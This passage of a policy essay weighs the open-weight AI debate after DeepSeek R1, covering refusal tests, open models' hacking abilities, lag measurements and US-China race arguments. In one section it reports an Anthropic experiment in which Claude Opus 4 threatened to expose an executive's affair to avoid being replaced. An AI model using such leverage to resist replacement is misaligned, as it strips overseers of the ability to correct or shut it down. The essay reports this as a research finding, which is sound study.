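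Brundage called himself an "open-source moderate" in his interview with ChinaTalk. He didn't think Mark Zuckerberg alone should decide whether to release a highly capable model that the Chinese, Russian or North Korean military could use, and he wanted the US government involved. But he also thought cutting off open source completely would be a mistake. He said nobody had prepared properly for AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered pandemics, but he could imagine feeling more confident about releasing such models once governments had done that work.

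Mowshowitz objected to DeepSeek's stated goal more than to R1, which he used for many of his own queries. DeepSeek intended to build AGI and then give it to everyone, and as far as he could tell, it had no plan for making this end well. "The plan is Yolo," he wrote. He thought that making systems smarter than people and giving them to anyone who wanted one would probably get everyone killed. The objection would apply equally to an American company such as Meta. Someone who shares LeCun's view that language models are nowhere near human-level intelligence has little reason to accept it. Mowshowitz and LeCun therefore disagree about openness largely because they disagree about what the technology will become.

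Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. Roon wrote that free weights distribute power to whoever has the most compute, rather than to all of humanity, and that compute would matter even more if training became cheaper. Mowshowitz agreed that compute would matter a lot in any future with powerful AI, but disputed that cheaper training would make it matter more. He also didn't accept that open models were a distraction, because it matters who can use the best models and for what.

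Roon's argument somewhat weakens LeCun's claim that everyone can profit from published work. A university can download the same 671 billion parameters as Microsoft, but it can't run as many copies of the model.

### Refusals, and what they are worth

Anthropic tested how R1-0528 responded to 24 questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning.

| Model | Questions refused, out of 24 |
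|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 |
| One Claude 4 model | 13 |
| Another Claude 4 model | 12 |

The rates are rough because there were so few questions, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. Clark told Congress that the R1 models rarely refused even plainly malicious requests. He also reported that they had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", which suggests their help didn't yet give attackers much more than they could already get.

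Refusals protect less in an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can train them away. Amodei made a broader version of this point to a Senate committee in July 2023. According to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that a company running its own model can monitor its use, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but loses these abilities once the weights are public.

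Moonshot tried a different kind of safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This is a sensible safeguard for an open model, because attackers can't recover what the model never learned simply by switching off its refusals. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

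By then, open models could do real damage of this kind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model used public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This supports Clark's worry about proliferation more than his finding about R1's risks did.

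### Who still publishes

Brundage doubted that DeepSeek's commitment to openness would last, because he expected its employees and the Chinese government to start questioning it as the models grew more capable. So far he has been wrong, at least about the company, which released the weights of V4 Pro in April 2026.

He has a stronger case about China as a whole. Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face early in 2026 and overtook Llama there, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand*. But Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November without releasing the weights. According to Trivium China, Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of Chinese open models abroad. Trivium cited reported talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

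*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) still counts Meta's Llama and Muse models among the open-weight families, but its timeline of key releases lists nothing from Meta after July 2024. Other American companies have moved toward open weights. Mozilla noted that a major US laboratory returned to them in the summer of 2026, and Amazon published the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December.

### The gap in December 2026

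Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. The scores come from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
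| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag keeps growing until the next open release, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its score that day was 337, compared with 368 for the leader, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. The true gap is probably larger, because laboratories may have reached the same level earlier with private models.

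Other measurements of the lag vary widely. Epoch AI's average for 2026 is four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The measurements differ most for V4 Pro, which a chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* put 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on record there, while CAISI put it eight months behind. Nearly two years after LeCun's post, open models hadn't passed closed ones on any of these measures. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks.

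### LeCun's later case

LeCun now argues that open models will win in the end because of market demand. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he recalled that internet companies in the 1990s had to buy proprietary machines and software from firms like Sun Microsystems, until cheap hardware running open software wiped those products out. The analogy has a weak point, since someone has to keep paying for the very expensive compute that each new frontier model requires. LeCun also called the dangers of open AI very widely overstated and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press.

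In November 2026, LeCun attacked Amodei personally, writing that he had been hyping the dangers of AI since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). LeCun has a point about GPT-2. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research vice-president, held back the full model in 2019 as too dangerous. Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size that was already public.

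Amodei said in July 2026 that he opposed banning open weights, and asked for mandatory safety testing alongside a crackdown on distillation and controls on chips. LeCun told the CFA Institute (2026) that regulating research leads to "regulatory capture by big tech". That is a better answer to these proposals than the charge that Amodei wants open models outlawed, because testing rules could cost a small open developer more than they cost Anthropic.

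LeCun's other complaint of 2026 is hard to reconcile with his original post. In July he said that the West no longer had a credible provider of open platforms: "They're all Chinese" (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He warned that a political decision could restrict those models overnight (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, 2026). If so, the country that open models come from matters a great deal, even though published weights stay published. Access to American models was not secure either. Washington had just blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5, a decision LeCun condemned (Kitson, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). He proposes Project Tapestry, in which many countries would train one open model together, each on its own data and hardware, and exchange only the parameters.

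## Whether DeepSeek made a dangerous race more likely

LeCun's plan for many countries to train one model together assumes that governments want to cooperate. In January 2025 many safety writers feared that DeepSeek had instead pushed the United States and China towards racing, but they disagreed about the remedy. Mowshowitz wanted Washington to calm down, Amodei wanted it to stay well ahead of China, and Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture, wanted an international ban on the most dangerous research.

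### The missile gap

Mowshowitz thought the reaction to DeepSeek could do more harm than the model itself. He compared talk of China winning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed the United States was well ahead, but the scare had already strengthened the case for building more missiles.

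Mowshowitz thought American AI companies were still ahead in January 2025. He feared that a government that believed otherwise would adopt a "race to AGI" mindset, stop making any sacrifices to keep AGI from killing people, and make AGI arrive sooner. He even thought officials might press companies to drop voluntary safety work. But he still wanted to keep the chip controls, and thought lifting them would be an equally serious mistake in the opposite direction.

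Mowshowitz conceded that racing could be reasonable if DeepSeek had a clear path to AGI and meant to publish the weights at once, Beijing was willing to let it, and the United States could neither prevent this nor negotiate. In that case, he asked, "What choice do we have?" But he doubted that Beijing would be willing, because the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control and nobody can control a published AGI. He expected officials to step in once they understood DeepSeek's goal, and he saw this as one reason to "pick up the phone" to Beijing before deciding that no deal was possible. DeepSeek had also signed a set of Chinese safety commitments, which Mowshowitz called symbolic but took as a good sign that the two sides could coordinate.

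Just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Yoshua Bengio said that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. This worry did not depend on anyone overestimating DeepSeek, because a competitor that really is close behind leaves less time for caution. Bengio also said that effort was going into "who's going to win the race" rather than into avoiding something "that blows up in our face" (Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*). He wanted governments to regulate AI and to fund much more safety research.

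A race would make regulation harder to pass. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in *What DeepSeek’s breakthrough says (and doesn’t say) about the ‘AI race’* (2025) that talk of a race makes it easier for people to claim that any rules at home will help China. She did not think the export controls had failed, but she complained that Washington discussed compute and national security so much that it had little room left for anything else.

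Two other warnings came out in the same week, though neither was about DeepSeek. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI late in 2024, announced his departure on the day of the crash. He described a "really bad equilibrium" in which one laboratory may want to be responsible but others cut corners to catch up, which pushes them all to speed up (Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). His argument would hold even if China had no AI companies, because American laboratories can cut corners to catch up with one another. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the AGI race was "a race towards the edge of a cliff".

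### Amodei's two worlds

Amodei shared the fear of a close race but concluded that the United States should try to win it by a wide margin. His January essay describes two possible worlds, depending on whether China obtains millions of chips.

Dario Amodei argued that if China could get millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with both the US and China having what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI equivalent to millions of Nobel-level experts. He did not expect this balance to hold. He thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with the help of its large industrial base, pull ahead in everything else too.

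Dario Amodei argued that if China couldn't get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies would have very powerful AI systems. Because AI can help to build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He added in a footnote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

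Amodei's essay is mostly about power, but he explained the link to safety soon afterwards in an interview with ChinaTalk. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked how someone who had warned about racing could favour a policy for winning the race. Amodei answered that when two countries are level, it is rational for both to keep going, because the technology has so much economic and military value. A country that is two years ahead, he said, might spend six months of its lead making its systems safe and still be in front.

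The United States could gain such a lead by developing AI faster, but then it would have less time to be careful. It could also gain one by slowing China down, which wouldn't reduce that time. This is why Amodei saw export controls as a safety policy as well as a security policy, though he said the approach "may be futile".

### Spending a lead

Amodei's example works because he assumes a two-year lead, which is much longer than the measured leads. If the United States stopped advancing for six months while China continued at its usual pace, it would still be 18 months ahead.

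| American lead | Left after six months of safety work | Safety time if the US spends a quarter of its lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Amodei's example) | 18 months | 6 months |
| 8 months (CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro) | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 months (Clark's estimate for R1) | Nothing | 6 weeks |

If the United States had a six-month lead, Amodei's six months of safety work would use up all of it. Six weeks is enough time to run more tests on a finished model, but probably not to discover how to control one that fails them.

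The calculation may be too pessimistic. Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying methods that American companies had already shown to work, which is easier than inventing them. If the American companies stopped, the Chinese ones would have less to copy and might slow down as well. Safety researchers can also work while the rest of a company carries on.

Amodei's own account of how a lead becomes durable raises a different problem. If AI starts to speed up AI research, each month brings more progress than the one before, so a pause would give up the most progress just when the systems are becoming most dangerous. A government hoping for a lasting advantage would be under great pressure not to pause then. Mowshowitz made a similar objection. He read the essay as a call to rush into AI that improves itself, and found that alarming from a company founded on safety.

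He also pointed out that Amodei treated each country as a single actor. A two-year American lead over China gives OpenAI no spare time if Google is two months behind. Amodei's answer in the interview was that American companies "can all be brought under the same law", whereas no higher authority governs both the United States and China. His plan therefore needs chip controls to create the lead and legislation to make companies use it for safety. But he also called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, which is the usual argument against such legislation. He would presumably say that a long enough lead removes the conflict, but until the United States has one, his argument helps opponents of the laws he wants.

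### "Necessary but not sufficient"

Clark told Congress in June 2025 that the United States could win the race to powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because "we have to get safety right". He thought such AI might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

Clark's example of an accident risk was an Anthropic experiment. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails implying that another model would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen this behaviour in the real world. He concluded that Americans could manage such risks at home but not in China.

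The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved in similar ways, so American companies had not yet learned how to prevent this behavior, despite leading the race. The experiment better supports his request that the government build up its capacity to test models. His other main recommendations were stronger chip controls and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. None of the three would have reserved any of the American lead for safety work.

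### Leahy's ban

Leahy argued in *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn’t be higher* that any lead would be a "fleeting illusion" unless governments restricted research on the most powerful systems. He saw R1 as a collection of engineering tricks rather than a scientific breakthrough, and the training code was simple enough for other teams to copy. He therefore expected American innovations to reach other countries within months, and eventually states such as North Korea. He also thought that whoever built AGI first would soon lose control of it, so even a secure lead would be worthless. He proposed an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with mutual monitoring, and compared it to the bans on chemical weapons and human cloning.

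Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations agreed with part of this but did not want a ban. He wrote that DeepSeek had built on other companies' models, and that this suggested the advantage of moving first "may be limited". He thought export controls mostly give a country time, which it then has to use by investing.

Leahy was right about how quickly the method would spread, but his claim about leads is too strong. Chinese models have stayed some months behind for years because American companies keep producing new methods as the old ones leak. Such a lead lasts only while the leader keeps advancing, so it is poorly suited to Amodei's purpose of slowing down.

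The simplicity that Leahy described would also make his proposed ban harder to enforce. A ban would probably have to rely on compute governance, and as methods need less compute, inspectors would have to find smaller stocks of chips. The chemical weapons comparison has another weakness, because governments gave up weapons of limited military use, whereas AGI could bring great wealth as well as power. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the existing arguments for danger were nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers stop. He advised people who wanted a pause to look for evidence that would convince both.

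### What DeepSeek changed in Washington

The clearest case of racing in response to DeepSeek is a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to bring some releases forward. Nolan reported that he made it on the day of the crash, when he also called R1 impressive and said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". Mowshowitz took the promise to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but it had said in December that it was aiming for the end of January. Altman's promise shows that he wanted to look fast, but not that OpenAI skipped any tests because of DeepSeek.

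Better evidence of shortcuts came that April. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days, rather than months, to examine new models. OpenAI also revised its safety framework that month to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first checked the effect on overall risk and announced the change. This is close to the equilibrium Adler had described. But OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, so the change can't be attributed to a Chinese rival alone.

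Much of the American policy that people later associated with DeepSeek had begun before the panic.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Probable effect of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety | None: the Republican platform had promised this in 2024 |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | None: planning began well before R1 |
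| 23 January | Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days | Little or none: the market panic was still four days away |
| 27 January | Altman promised earlier releases | Direct response |
| 11 February | Vice-President JD Vance criticised AI regulation in Paris | Perhaps a sharper tone |
| 23 July | The White House published the Action Plan | Perhaps more emphasis on China and open models |

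David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved the president right to revoke Biden's order. Trump had revoked it the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision already made, much as Thibaut had warned people would. Leahy had listed Sacks among the people around Trump who were concerned about AGI and might support an international deal, which now looks like a misjudgement.

At the Paris summit, Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration, but China signed. Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity. The summit disappointed Bengio's side of the argument, but the organisers had moved its focus from safety to investment and adoption long before DeepSeek released R1.

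The Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, told agencies to remove rules that held AI back. It also backed research into how models work and how to control them, and assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, as Clark had requested a month earlier. So Mowshowitz's fear came only partly true. The White House adopted the language of a race and rejected most regulation, but it did not abandon safety research. However, it did little to make companies use any of their lead for safety work, and in July 2026 Amodei was still asking for mandatory testing.

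### Whether Beijing was racing

These arguments assume that China was in the race. Liang wanted AGI, but that does not show that the Chinese government did. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Washington Post that DeepSeek had not been the "chosen one" among China's start-ups and had probably surprised the government.

Beijing embraced the company quickly. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and one with Xi Jinping four weeks later. By March the press had reported that officials were restricting some DeepSeek employees' foreign travel, which suggests that they had begun to treat the company's knowledge as a national asset. Yet the government's main AI policy of 2025, the "AI Plus" plan released in August, set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, and none for building AGI. On this evidence, China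 was competing hard in AI but had not declared a national race to AGI. A secret programme is possible, and a government that wants better AI for factories may end up funding much of the research that AGI would require.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the US and China would race by default. He favoured trying to cooperate but was sceptical that it would work, partly because, as he understood it, Beijing had shown little interest when American officials raised AI safety. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, and said "we should absolutely seize that 10%".

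At a summit in Washington in September 2026, twenty months after Mowshowitz's advice to pick up the phone, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). These steps weaken Amodei's point about Chinese reluctance, although agreeing to talk is a small commitment.

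The agreement commits the two governments to little. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, in which they promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the channel. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

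A channel like this could keep one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. It doesn't slow either country down or give either the right to inspect the other's data centres, which Leahy's ban would require. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). About a week later, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's call may be partly tactical, since the country that is behind gains more from a slower race. But the US was the one to refuse publicly, whereas Amodei had expected China to be the reluctant side.
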